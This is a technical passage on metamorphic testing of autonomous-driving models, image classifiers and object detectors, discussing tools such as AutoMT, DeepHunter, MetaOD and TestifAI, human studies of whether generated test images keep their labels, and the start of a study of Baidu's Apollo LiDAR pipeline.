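Three experts in metamorphic testing compared AutoMT's relations with the original traffic rules. About 94 per cent of their ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". One objection was to a relation that required the car to slow down whenever AutoMT added a 50 km/h sign. A car already driving at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down, so the test would produce a false alarm. RMT's speed-sign rule has the same flaw. Another relation required the car to keep its current speed at a green light, so a stationary car that never moved off would pass the test.

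Liang and colleagues reply that the database search selects only scenes in which the relation makes sense. But a language model selects the scenes, and 10 per cent of AutoMT's German tests failed the automated check for logical consistency. Comparing the recorded speed with the number on the sign would be more reliable. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), a simulator study, likewise requires every starting scenario to meet the conditions of its relation.

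AutoMT's red-light relation is weaker than the traffic rule it comes from. The rule requires the car to stop, but AutoMT's vocabulary contains only "slow down", "turn left", "turn right" and "keep current". A model that slows from 50 to 40 km/h and drives through the red light can therefore pass the test. Drivers who watched such a case expected a full stop. Liang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the driving models, which rarely predict a speed of zero, but the relation would have accepted the same result from any model.

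They showed 118 test pairs to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the model's behaviour was reasonable. The drivers' judgements compare with the relations as follows:

| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| No violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers considered a third of the violations reasonable (14.8 of 44.1 per cent of all cases). In one of these, AutoMT had added snow and the model kept its speed. The relations also missed 39 per cent of the behaviour that the drivers found unreasonable (19.0 of 48.3 per cent of all cases). The drivers' verdicts matched the results of the relations in 66 per cent of cases, where chance would give about 50 per cent. The drivers did not agree well with each other either, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard.

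*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that relations need not be complete or perfect to be useful for testing. This is reasonable when an imperfect relation causes false alarms, because a person can review and discard them. But when a relation is too weak, the test misses faults without raising an alarm that would prompt anyone to look for them.

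### Using violations to choose the next test

CREAD, presented in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026), uses each test result to decide what to test next, whereas RMT and AutoMT only record violations. One agent creates a traffic scenario and a disturbance such as fog, which CREAD represents as errors in the car's estimates of speed and position. A simple simulator runs the scenario with and without the disturbance. A second agent reports a violation if the disturbance makes the driving much worse, for instance by causing a collision. A coordinator then favours scenarios similar to those that have produced failures, while also looking for new kinds.

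On a simulated highway, this feedback raised the number of failures per 100 scenarios from 14 to 52. On a roundabout it made no clear difference (52 failures with feedback, 58 without). The number of different failure types hardly changed in either setting, so many of the additional highway failures may be variations on the same problem. The simulated car followed fixed rules, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on a trained network.

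### Driving models that explain themselves

Many newer driving models combine camera images with a language model and generate a written reason before planning a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased the object named in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always match these explanations, so testers have to check the path itself.

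Even without editing, the model Alpamayo-1.5 moved in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up further to the right, so the road's curve may explain some of Alpamayo's mismatches.

A model can also react to the wrong things. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), vision-language models changed their driving decisions about equally often whether the masked object was relevant or irrelevant, while people changed theirs only when it was relevant. A directional relation alone would miss this fault, so testers should pair it with an invariance relation. For example, the car should slow down for a pedestrian but not for a new tree. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both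 kinds of change. Its model's internal representation of the scene reacted strongly to an added pedestrian and only weakly to different weather or lighting, although this does not show that the car would brake hard enough.

Some models hardly use the picture at all. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) used general vision-language models to drive a simulated car. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose to slow down in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of 12 runs. It would pass a test that checked only whether it slowed for a pedestrian, but comparing its decisions with and without the pedestrian would show that they are the same.

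Another model repeated its answer for only 21 per cent of identical images. A single pair of runs shows very little about a model this inconsistent, so testers need to repeat each run to separate the effect of the pedestrian from chance.

None of these checks shows whether the car brakes hard enough. The grading instructions in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) cover only whether the model noticed an added hazard and reacted logically, not whether it chose the best manoeuvre, so weak braking can earn a good grade.

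Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, measure how strongly driving models respond to a change in the situation, such as a light turning red. They describe the change in words and compare the model's path with a reference path for the new situation. Most of the 13 models they tested either reacted too strongly or kept to their original path. However, the reference path acts as an oracle, so a model may be marked down for choosing a different path that is equally safe.

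Testers can instead calculate how hard the car must brake. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The experimenters choose T, the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian's path at its current speed v. To stop before the path, the car must brake at v/(2T) or harder. At 50 km/h and T = 2 s, this is about 3.5 m/s². A model that brakes at 2 m/s² satisfies the rule "should slow down" but still reaches the pedestrian's path at about 33 km/h.

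## Transformed images for classifiers and object detectors

A tester checking an image classifier doesn't have to choose a tolerance, as they would for steering angles and speeds, because two categories are either the same or different. The difficult choice is how far to change the picture. If the change is too small, almost any network passes, and if it is too large, the picture may no longer match its label.

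### How far a picture can change

How far an image can be transformed without changing what it shows depends on both the transformation and the image. Rotating a 6 by 180° turns it into a 9, but an 8 remains an 8, and a 10° rotation changes neither digit. Mirroring is safe for a photo of a cat but turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign. A slight blur leaves a nearby lorry recognisable but may erase a distant bird that covers only a few pixels.

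Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried to enforce such limits automatically with *DeepHunter*, a fuzzer, which is a program that generates test inputs through repeated random changes. (This is a different Xie from the one who planted bugs in Weka's classifiers.) Four of its eight transformations alter the pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and the other four alter the geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).

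For pixel values, DeepHunter accepts an altered image if only a few pixels have changed, by any amount, or if no pixel has changed by much. Let N be the number of pixels, L₀ the number that differ from the original and L∞ the largest difference. The condition is

L₀ < αN or L∞ < 255β.

For example, a white-on-black image of a handwritten digit may have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 255. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, a transformed image passes if at most 15 pixels have changed or if every change is smaller than 51.

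| Change to the digit | Pixels changed | Largest change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the background by 40 | About 600 | 40 | Accepted |
| Brighten the background by 40 twice | About 600 | 80 | Rejected |
| Turn ten black pixels white | 10 | 255 | Accepted |

The second image fails because DeepHunter compares it with the original, not with the image from the previous step. Otherwise, many small changes could add up to a large one.

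The third image shows a weakness in the condition, which limits the size of a change but not its effect on the image's meaning. Ten white pixels in a row can put a bar on top of a 1 and make it look like a 7. The other half of the condition would allow a grey bird to be blurred away if it is only 30 levels darker than the sky, because no pixel would change by more than 30. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) complain more generally that methods for keeping altered images recognisable rely on imprecise heuristics.

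Pixel limits don't work for geometric changes, because moving a white digit sideways by one pixel turns many black pixels white along its edges. So DeepHunter may alter an image's geometry only once, but may alter its pixel values repeatedly. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a shorter paper on the same tool, Xie, Chen and colleagues say that in their experience repeated geometric changes tend to produce invalid images. The tester still has to cap the angle of rotation, because a single half-turn is allowed under this rule and turns a 6 into a 9.

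### DeepHunter's search for failures

DeepHunter starts with a queue of images, called seeds, that the network classifies correctly. It picks a seed, alters it and runs the network on the result. If the label changes, the mistake must be on the altered image, because the network classified the seed correctly, so DeepHunter saves the altered image as a failure. If the label stays the same and the image raises neuron coverage or a similar measure, DeepHunter adds the image to the queue and may alter it again later. It discards the rest.

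Xie, Chen and colleagues ran the tool on two small networks, LeNet-4 for handwritten digits and ResNet-20 for the photographs in CIFAR-10. They used 500 seeds and 2,000 rounds for each network. The table lists the failures for LeNet-4. Neuron coverage guided the tool in every row except the last.

| How the tool picks the next seed | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Prefers seeds it has used less often | 2,096 |
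| Picks any seed with equal probability | 2,030 |
| Prefers new seeds (TensorFuzz's method) | 680 |
| Prefers new seeds (DeepTest's method) | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage | 390 |

Picking seeds with equal probability worked almost as well as choosing them by how often the tool had already used them. Most of the advantage over DeepTest's method therefore came from not returning repeatedly to the newest images. The 2,096 failures come from 500 pictures, an average of four each, so they are not 2,096 separate weaknesses.

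The comparison with random testing is less clear. A guided search keeps altering images that it has already altered, so the images that fail may have gone through more changes. *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, a page of samples from the tool, includes an image of the digit 3 that failed only after a chain of 14 steps. Xie, Chen and colleagues don't report how long the chains were with and without guidance.

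According to Xie, Ma and colleagues, up to 98 per cent of the generated images kept the meaning of the original. Even 2 per cent of invalid images can matter, because they are likely to be reported as failures. Suppose DeepHunter generates 1,000 images, of which 20 no longer show the original category, and the network correctly changes its classification for all 20. If it also misclassifies 30 of the valid images, 20 of the 50 reported failures, or 40 per cent, are false alarms.

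The tool can also do differential testing by comparing a network with a quantized copy, which stores its weights less precisely so that it can run on a phone. Xie, Ma and colleagues report that the tool found four times as many defects in MobileNet, a network designed for phones, as TensorFuzz did.

### Adding an object to the scene

An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a category and a rectangle around it, called a bounding box. Wang and Su (2020), in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, check detectors by pasting another object into the picture. Their tool, MetaOD, cuts objects out of photographs, selects one that suits the scene and tries it at different distances from an object that is already there. If D(x) is the list of detections in picture x and o is the added object, the relation is

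D(x with o added), leaving out o, = D(x).

If the detector finds a dog and a car in the original image, it should still find both after MetaOD inserts a suitcase on the pavement.

The boxes seldom match to the pixel, so a tester has to decide how far they may move. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If a box of 100 × 100 pixels slides 10 pixels sideways, the ratio is 9,000 / 11,000, or about 0.82. The tester would report a violation at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.5.

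Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained TensorFlow models, and found tens of thousands of failures. They also retrained a model on the pictures that had caused errors. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that runs from 0 to 100, rose by 13 per cent, from 9.3 to 10.5. Good detectors of the time scored above 40 on ordinary photographs, and the result doesn't show whether retraining would help them too.

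Some violations are false alarms. If the suitcase covers most of the dog, the detector may reasonably stop reporting the dog. Detectors also report only objects above a confidence threshold, so with a threshold of 0.50, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a lost object even though the confidence has barely changed.

Other violations are real errors that might never occur outside the test. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues that a pasted picture may not look real, and that a failure on such an image may reveal little about the detector's ability. It instead reconstructs vehicles in 3D from photographs and uses the scene's vanishing point to place them in empty spaces.

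*The Elephant in the Room* (2018), which moved randomly chosen objects from one photograph to another, considers whether unfamiliar combinations are a fair test. It acknowledges that a network may never have seen two such objects together, but argues that nobody can expect the training data to contain every pair, and that people recognise objects out of context, if more slowly. This is a good argument for testing a car's detector, which will eventually encounter unexpected objects such as a sofa on the motorway, but a weaker one for testing a detector that sorts parcels under a fixed camera.

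MetaOD's relation excludes the added object, so a detector that misses a pasted pedestrian passes as long as it still detects everything else. Checking for the added object would need no further labelling, because the tester already knows what the tool pasted and where.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) test detectors by removing an object from an image. This can reveal, for example, that a detector recognises a keyboard only because there is a screen behind it, but the tool has to generate the background that the object was hiding. *ObjTest*, which was tried on three sizes of the detector YOLOv5, can add, remove or replace objects.

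### Confident detections that fail

In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues (2023) asked whether a detector's uncertainty helps predict which objects it will stop detecting. They modified the detector YOLO to switch off some neurons at random, and measured its uncertainty by how much its outputs varied as a result.

They used 183,361 objects that the detector had found reliably in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each object, they pasted other objects into the picture at five distances from the region that had most influenced the detection, making 100 new pictures per distance. A test failed if the category changed, the box moved too far or the detector lost the object.

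The average failure rate was 14.2 per cent. Among objects that the detector had located and classified about equally well, those with low uncertainty failed more often. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues conclude that high-confidence detections are not reliable. Their data suggest another explanation, which is that the uncertain objects came mostly from crowded scenes, where one more object makes less difference. Either way, a tester who checked only uncertain detections to save effort would miss many of the failures.

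They then retrained the detector on pictures with added objects, placed either at random or where earlier failures had occurred, and repeated the tests.

| Objects added per training picture | Failure rate, random places | Objects that failed more often | Failure rate, failure places | Objects that failed more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 39.3% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 12.5% | 30.7% |
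| 3 | 14.1% | 38.3% | 10.3% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 33.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 36.4% | 11.4% | 32.4% |

Random placement hardly helped, and with four or five objects it made the detector worse. Placing three objects where the detector had failed gave the best result, but even then about a quarter of the objects failed more often than before, which the average alone does not show. The second round also reused photographs from which the training pictures were made. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the retrained detector may have become worse on those.

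### Several changes at once

A real picture can be dark, blurred and badly compressed at once, and a network that handles each problem alone may fail when they occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy under such combinations without testing every one.

Three transformations, each with a severity from 0 (no change) to 5, give 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the image unchanged, 15 apply a single change, 75 apply two and 125 apply all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. With four transformations, it runs 171 of 1,296.

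Its score is the share of altered pictures that the model classifies correctly according to the original labels. The tests covered a language model, RoBERTa, and four vision models:

| Pictures | Model | Accuracy before any change | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shearing |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
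| Road scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | Shifting, scaling, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | Darkening, transmission errors, blur, overexposure |

The simplest way to predict accuracy under a combination of changes is to assume that the changes act independently. Arif and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three single changes, and they expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. This formula counts the model's original mistakes once for each change. If three changes had no effect on YOLOv11, its accuracy would stay at 0.822, but the formula would give 0.822³, or about 0.56. Dividing each single-change accuracy by the original accuracy, multiplying these ratios together, and then multiplying once by the original accuracy avoids the problem.

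TestifAI makes its predictions with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, rather than with this formula. The forest is trained on the results for single changes and pairs. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7 per cent. The error reached 0.109, or about 11 percentage points, when all three changes had a severity of 3 or more, conditions that were not in the training data.

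More than 90 per cent of the errors for individual combinations were within 10 points, but this includes the 91 combinations used for training. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to 17 per cent of the predictions for those combinations could be off by more than 10 points. The direction of the errors also matters, because overestimating a model's accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it. Arif and colleagues define the error as predicted minus actual accuracy, but they describe a positive error as an underestimate when it is an overestimate.

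With three transformations, running only single changes and pairs saves 58 per cent of the work. TestifAI also stops a test early once its result has settled, which raised the saving to between 62 and 83 per cent for the vision models. Predictions were less accurate for digits and traffic signs than for the CIFAR-10 photographs and road scenes, although the road-scene tests used only 1,000 pictures. Arif and colleagues attribute the difference to how regularly a model's accuracy declines as changes accumulate. They also advise running some combinations of three when testers have reason to expect an effect that does not appear in any pair.

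Combining changes makes it harder to keep the labels valid, since several mild changes can together make a picture unrecognisable. TestifAI leaves the choice of transformations to the user, but can filter combinations with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how much a set of altered pictures differs from the originals. For road scenes, combinations with a KID up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to Arif and colleagues. They judged a combination with a KID of 0.044 valid and one with a KID of 0.088 probably invalid, although both had a total severity of 10.

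KID was much less useful on CIFAR-10. Pictures with the same KID could be recognisable or unrecognisable, and some with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. KID describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't show whether a particular picture is still recognisable.

### Errors that only labels reveal

Labelled corruption benchmarks apply many of the same transformations in a fixed form. CIFAR-10-C, for example, contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, at several severities. Each altered picture keeps its original label, and the score is the model's accuracy. TestifAI computes its score the same way, although Arif and colleagues call their tests metamorphic.

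WideResNet-28-10 misclassifies 530 of the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 photographs (5.3 per cent). Suppose its accuracy in artificial fog is 80 per cent and its answers divide as follows. The last three columns show the results from a plain comparison of the two answers, from DeepHunter's rule and from a labelled benchmark.

| Original | In fog | Pictures | Plain comparison | DeepHunter | Labelled benchmark |
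|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7,900 | Pass | Pass | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 1,570 | Violation | Failure | Error |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | Violation | Not tested | Correct |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | 330 | Pass | Not tested | Error |
| Wrong | Different wrong label | 100 | Violation | Not tested | Error |

Only the labelled benchmark reveals the 330 consistent errors. DeepHunter also misses the 100 pictures with two different wrong labels, because it starts only from pictures that the network gets right. However, the benchmark's overall score understates the damage. The fog changes 15.7 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and another 1 per cent from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by only 14.7 percentage points.

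A labelled benchmark produces the same false alarms as a metamorphic test when a transformation goes too far. If an image is so blurred that the bird in it is no longer recognizable, the label is still "bird", and every other answer counts as an error.

The difference between the violations MetaOD reports and the errors found by checking against labels is larger for detectors that make more mistakes on the original images. If a detector misses a pedestrian both before and after MetaOD adds a suitcase to the scene, MetaOD reports no violation, whereas checking against labels would reveal both misses.

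Testers can estimate the number of consistent errors in unlabelled footage by labelling a random sample of the pairs that passed. In the example above, 8,230 pairs pass the plain comparison and 4 per cent of them are consistent errors, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12.

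## Whether people agree that the label survives

Tian and colleagues themselves checked DeepTest's violations for false alarms. For *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella instead paid 220 crowd workers to judge pictures from five test generators, programs that search for images a network gets wrong.

A generated image can have three separate properties. It is realistic if it looks like something from the real world, and valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the classifier's categories. Its label survives if that category is the one the tester expects. A crudely edited image of a dog can look fake and still be valid, because it clearly shows a dog. A flawless handwritten 6 is realistic and valid, but if the tester made it from a 5 and still expects a 5, the label has not survived, and 6 is the correct answer.

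### Five generators and 220 judges

Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, alter pixels. DeepXplore (here adapted to test a single network) changes the picture's brightness or covers parts of it, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws the digit.

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both use generative networks. For digits, Sinvad uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture. Sinvad adds random amounts to individual numbers in the list. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative network's first layers.

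Riccio and Tonella ran the tools on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN) and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. Each tool except DeepJanus, which could not be used on ImageNet, also produced 20 images for ImageNet. The network under test had misclassified all these images. The intended label was 5 for every digit and pizza for every ImageNet image.

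Two workers judged each image. For digit images, they picked one of the ten digits or "not a digit". For ImageNet, they chose pizza, or the class the network predicted, or another object, or no object. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two workers disagreed.

The workers found most of the remaining images valid. On handwritten digits, the share judged valid was 81 per cent for DeepXplore and at least 99 per cent for the other tools. On house numbers, it ranged from 61 per cent for DeepJanus to 96 per cent for DLFuzz. On ImageNet, it was 60 per cent for Sinvad, 90 per cent for DeepXplore and 100 per cent for the other two.

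The label survived much less often. Among the valid handwritten digits, 99 per cent of those from DLFuzz were still 5s, as were 93 per cent from DeepJanus and 92 per cent from DeepXplore, but only 58 per cent from Sinvad and 54 per cent from Feature Perturbations. On house numbers, the average over the five tools was 38 per cent, and the rate was only 9 per cent for both Sinvad and DeepJanus. On ImageNet, the rate was at least 83 per cent for every tool, but Sinvad's 83 per cent is five images out of six, because the workers disagreed about ten of its 20 images and rejected four more.

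### Why a realistic 5 becomes a 6

A VAE's decoder learns to produce a plausible digit from almost any latent vector near those of its training images. If a tool moves step by step from the vector of a 5 towards that of a 6, the decoder produces 5s whose lower curve gradually closes. The tool stops when the classifier's output changes. With an accurate classifier, this happens at about the point where people would change their answer, so the final picture often looks like a 6 to them.

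Sinvad's developers were looking for such borderline pictures. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) reports a study in which more than 500 people were shown 800 images. Participants found Sinvad's images more confusing than those of other methods and took longer to judge them, which Kang and colleagues regard as evidence that the images are realistic. Borderline images help show which categories a classifier confuses, but they make poor follow-up inputs for an invariance relation.

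DLFuzz can make many tiny changes to the pixels in an image of the digit 5, each pushing the network slightly towards a wrong answer. The effects of these changes add up inside the network and can change its answer, even though a person still sees a 5.

This explanation does not account for every result. DLFuzz kept only half its labels on house numbers, but these pictures are small, often blurred and sometimes show part of a neighbouring digit, so the workers may have misread some of them regardless of the noise. Including unaltered house numbers in the surveys would have shown how often that happens. DeepJanus does not use a latent space, and Riccio and Tonella attribute its poor result to an outline format designed for handwriting.

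The percentages also come from a single starting category per dataset. A 5 needs only one more stroke to become a 6, but other digits may be harder to change.

### Correcting a failure count

Sinvad reported 100 failures on house numbers. The two workers agreed about the validity of 74 of these images. They found 67 valid, and about six of those still showed a 5. If the other 26 images were similar, the corrected count is

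100 × (67/74) × (6/67) ≈ 8.

The count would be 6 if none of the 26 disputed images had kept its label and 32 if all of them had. The table applies the same correction to all five tools, with the number of surviving labels calculated from the published percentages.

| Generator | Failures reported | Workers agreed | Valid | Still a 5 | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 | 60 |
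| DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 | 48 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 | 37 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 | 5 |

The corrected count may miss some errors. If the workers see a 6 and the network returns 8, the network is wrong, even though the picture no longer shows a 5. Comparing the workers' answers with the network's would catch these errors.

The correction requires the share of lost labels among the reported failures, not among all altered images, and the two can differ greatly. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *DILLEMA*. Their tool writes a caption for a photograph and has a language model change a detail in it, such as the colour of a bird. A diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step, then redraws the scene along the original edges. Crowd workers found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images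 had kept their label, but only 82.7 per cent of the images that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong had done so.

On average, three classifiers failed on 47.0 per cent of the edited images. Baresi and colleagues multiplied this by 0.827 to get 38.9 per cent, but their two survey results are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 misclassified 53 per cent of the edited images. If 17.3 per cent of those had lost their label, then at least 9 per cent of all the edited images had. A random sample of 300 would then include about 28 such images, but the workers found only one. They may have judged more leniently in one survey than in the other, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 47 per cent.

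### Automatic validity checkers

Paying people to look at every image is expensive, so researchers have built automatic checkers from variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE trained on the classifier's training images reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The checker rejects an image if its reconstruction is too poor.

The main difficulty is setting the threshold. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) choose the threshold that best separates the training data from a second dataset with different contents. For handwritten digits, Riccio and Tonella use pictures of clothing as the second dataset. Another checker, SelfOracle, needs no second dataset. It fits a statistical distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data, and the tester decides what share of normal images it may reject.

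Riccio and Tonella report that the two checkers matched the workers' validity judgements in 78 per cent of cases on average, and call this a good match. But the workers accepted most of the images, so a checker that approved everything would have matched them in about 88 per cent of cases, averaged in the same way.

Many of the errors came from images with slight changes to the background. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a VAE trained on them reproduces faint noise badly. Dola and colleagues' checker rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted. This casts doubt on their finding that an average of 42 per cent of the tests from three generators were invalid, because DLFuzz was one of the three.

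On ImageNet, both checkers approved every image, including four from Sinvad in which the workers saw no real object. ImageNet is so varied that the VAE learns to reproduce almost any edge or texture, so it can also reconstruct a meaningless patchwork of them. The second dataset, photographs of celebrities, did not help, because the VAE also reproduced many of the faces well.

Even a perfect validity checker would not detect a changed label. Both checkers classified all of Sinvad's house-number images as valid, but few of them still showed a 5.

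*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead trains a checker on people's validity judgements. The checker compares each altered image with the original on 13 measures, some based on pixels and others on features that a network extracts. Comparing with the original suits metamorphic testing better, because the tester always has the source image.

### Newer image generators

Better image generators have not removed the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of generator in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, using the same search algorithm with each. The three were VAEs, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. The search keeps the latent vectors whose pictures bring the classifier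 closest to a mistake, then recombines and alters them until the classifier's answer changes.

Two people again judged each image, and 364 took part in total. The table shows how many of the reported failures they confirmed as valid images with the original label, for searches that began with the larger of two step sizes.

| Pictures | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
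| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Overall, they confirmed 363 of 1,104 failures, or 33 per cent. Images on which the judges disagreed count as unconfirmed here, so these shares are lower than they would be by Riccio and Tonella's method. The diffusion model did best on photographs but worst on digits. (Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. Their table gives 37 and 5, a difference of 32.)

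They found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less likely to keep their label. But for the diffusion model on house numbers, 15 of 26 valid images kept their label with the smaller step, and only 4 of 22 did with the larger one.

One remedy is to keep the latent vector close to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, replace a vector w with

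w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average vector and ψ lies between 0 and 1. Smaller values of ψ give more typical pictures. With ψ = 0.6, annotators accepted 20 of 25 handwritten digits, compared with 11 of 25 without the change. For CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17 of 25, which could be chance. The accepted images also became more alike, so a tester gains validity at the cost of variety.

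Another remedy is to penalise changes to the picture itself. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that steers a diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong, while keeping the pixels close to those of the first image. About 20 people rated its ImageNet pictures separately for realism and for whether the label still applied.

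| Method | Label preserved | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| Maryam and colleagues' diffusion method | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry, which uses a GAN | 29% | 0.39 |

The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and the middle row is based on just four images. Still, HyNeA's large lead over Mimicry fits the explanation for DLFuzz's success on handwritten digits, since HyNeA and DLFuzz both stay close to the starting picture.

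### Edited driving scenes

An edit to a driving scene must preserve many things. Baresi and colleagues also asked workers about 100 edited street scenes. Where the workers reached a consensus, the road had survived in 98.9 per cent of scenes and the vehicles in all of them, but the pedestrians in only 11 of 13. A network that labels every pixel had an error rate on pedestrians 34 percentage points higher on the edited scenes than on the originals. Some of those extra errors may have occurred because the edit had removed the pedestrians.

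For a steering model, the shape of the road matters most. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a survey in which people compared 108 simulator frames with edited versions and judged whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer for 87 pairs, and for 23 of those pairs the answer was that the road had changed.

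The study also used an automatic checker, which marks the road in both pictures and measures how well the two areas match. Of the 51 pairs it approved, people thought the road had changed in three, or about 6 per cent. (The paper reports 3 per cent because it divides by all 87 pairs.) The checker rejected 16 of the 64 pairs in which people thought the road was the same. Such a rejection wastes only computing time and is less harmful than approving a bad pair, which produces a false alarm. This checker is better suited to metamorphic testing than a VAE because it tests the property that the relation depends on.

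The researchers left out snow and rain because a driver might steer differently on the same road when it is slippery. DeepTest and DeepRoad, however, had assumed that the correct steering angle stays the same in such weather.

Realism matters even when an edit preserves the road. In a second survey, people rated the realism of pictures from three editing methods. The method rated least realistic caused the most failures when the researchers used the edited pictures as camera input for a simulated car. In the least familiar conditions, such as dust storms, the steering model DAVE-2 left its lane 66 times with this method, compared with seven and four times with the other two. All these pictures had passed the road check, so the model may have been reacting to editing flaws that no real camera would record.

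## Faults in a working driving system and failures on the road

The steering networks that DeepTest and DeepRoad examined were contest entries. In 2019, Zhou and Sun, two software-testing researchers, published the results of testing Apollo, a working driving system that the Chinese company Baidu runs in its own cars and offers to other developers.

### Stray points outside the road

Apollo relies partly on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to an object by timing how long its light takes to return. The scanner in this case, Velodyne's HDL-64E, covers the full circle around the car up to 120 metres away. It records more than a million points a second, and a frame in Zhou and Sun's test normally contained more than 100,000 points.

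Apollo turns the frames into a list of obstacles in five steps:

1. A filter uses a detailed map to discard every point outside the region of interest, which consists of the roads and junctions where the car can drive.
2. A convolutional network groups the remaining points into obstacles (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects).
3. Another routine draws a box around each obstacle.
4. A tracker follows the obstacles from frame to frame.
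5. A last routine smooths each obstacle's category over time, so that it switches less often.

Zhou and Sun tested the first three steps together. Let O be the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in a frame, and O′ the set it finds after the tester has added a few points outside the region of interest. Their relation is

O ⊆ O′,

so every obstacle in the original list must also be in the new one. An insect 100 metres away, for example, should not hide a pedestrian in front of the car.

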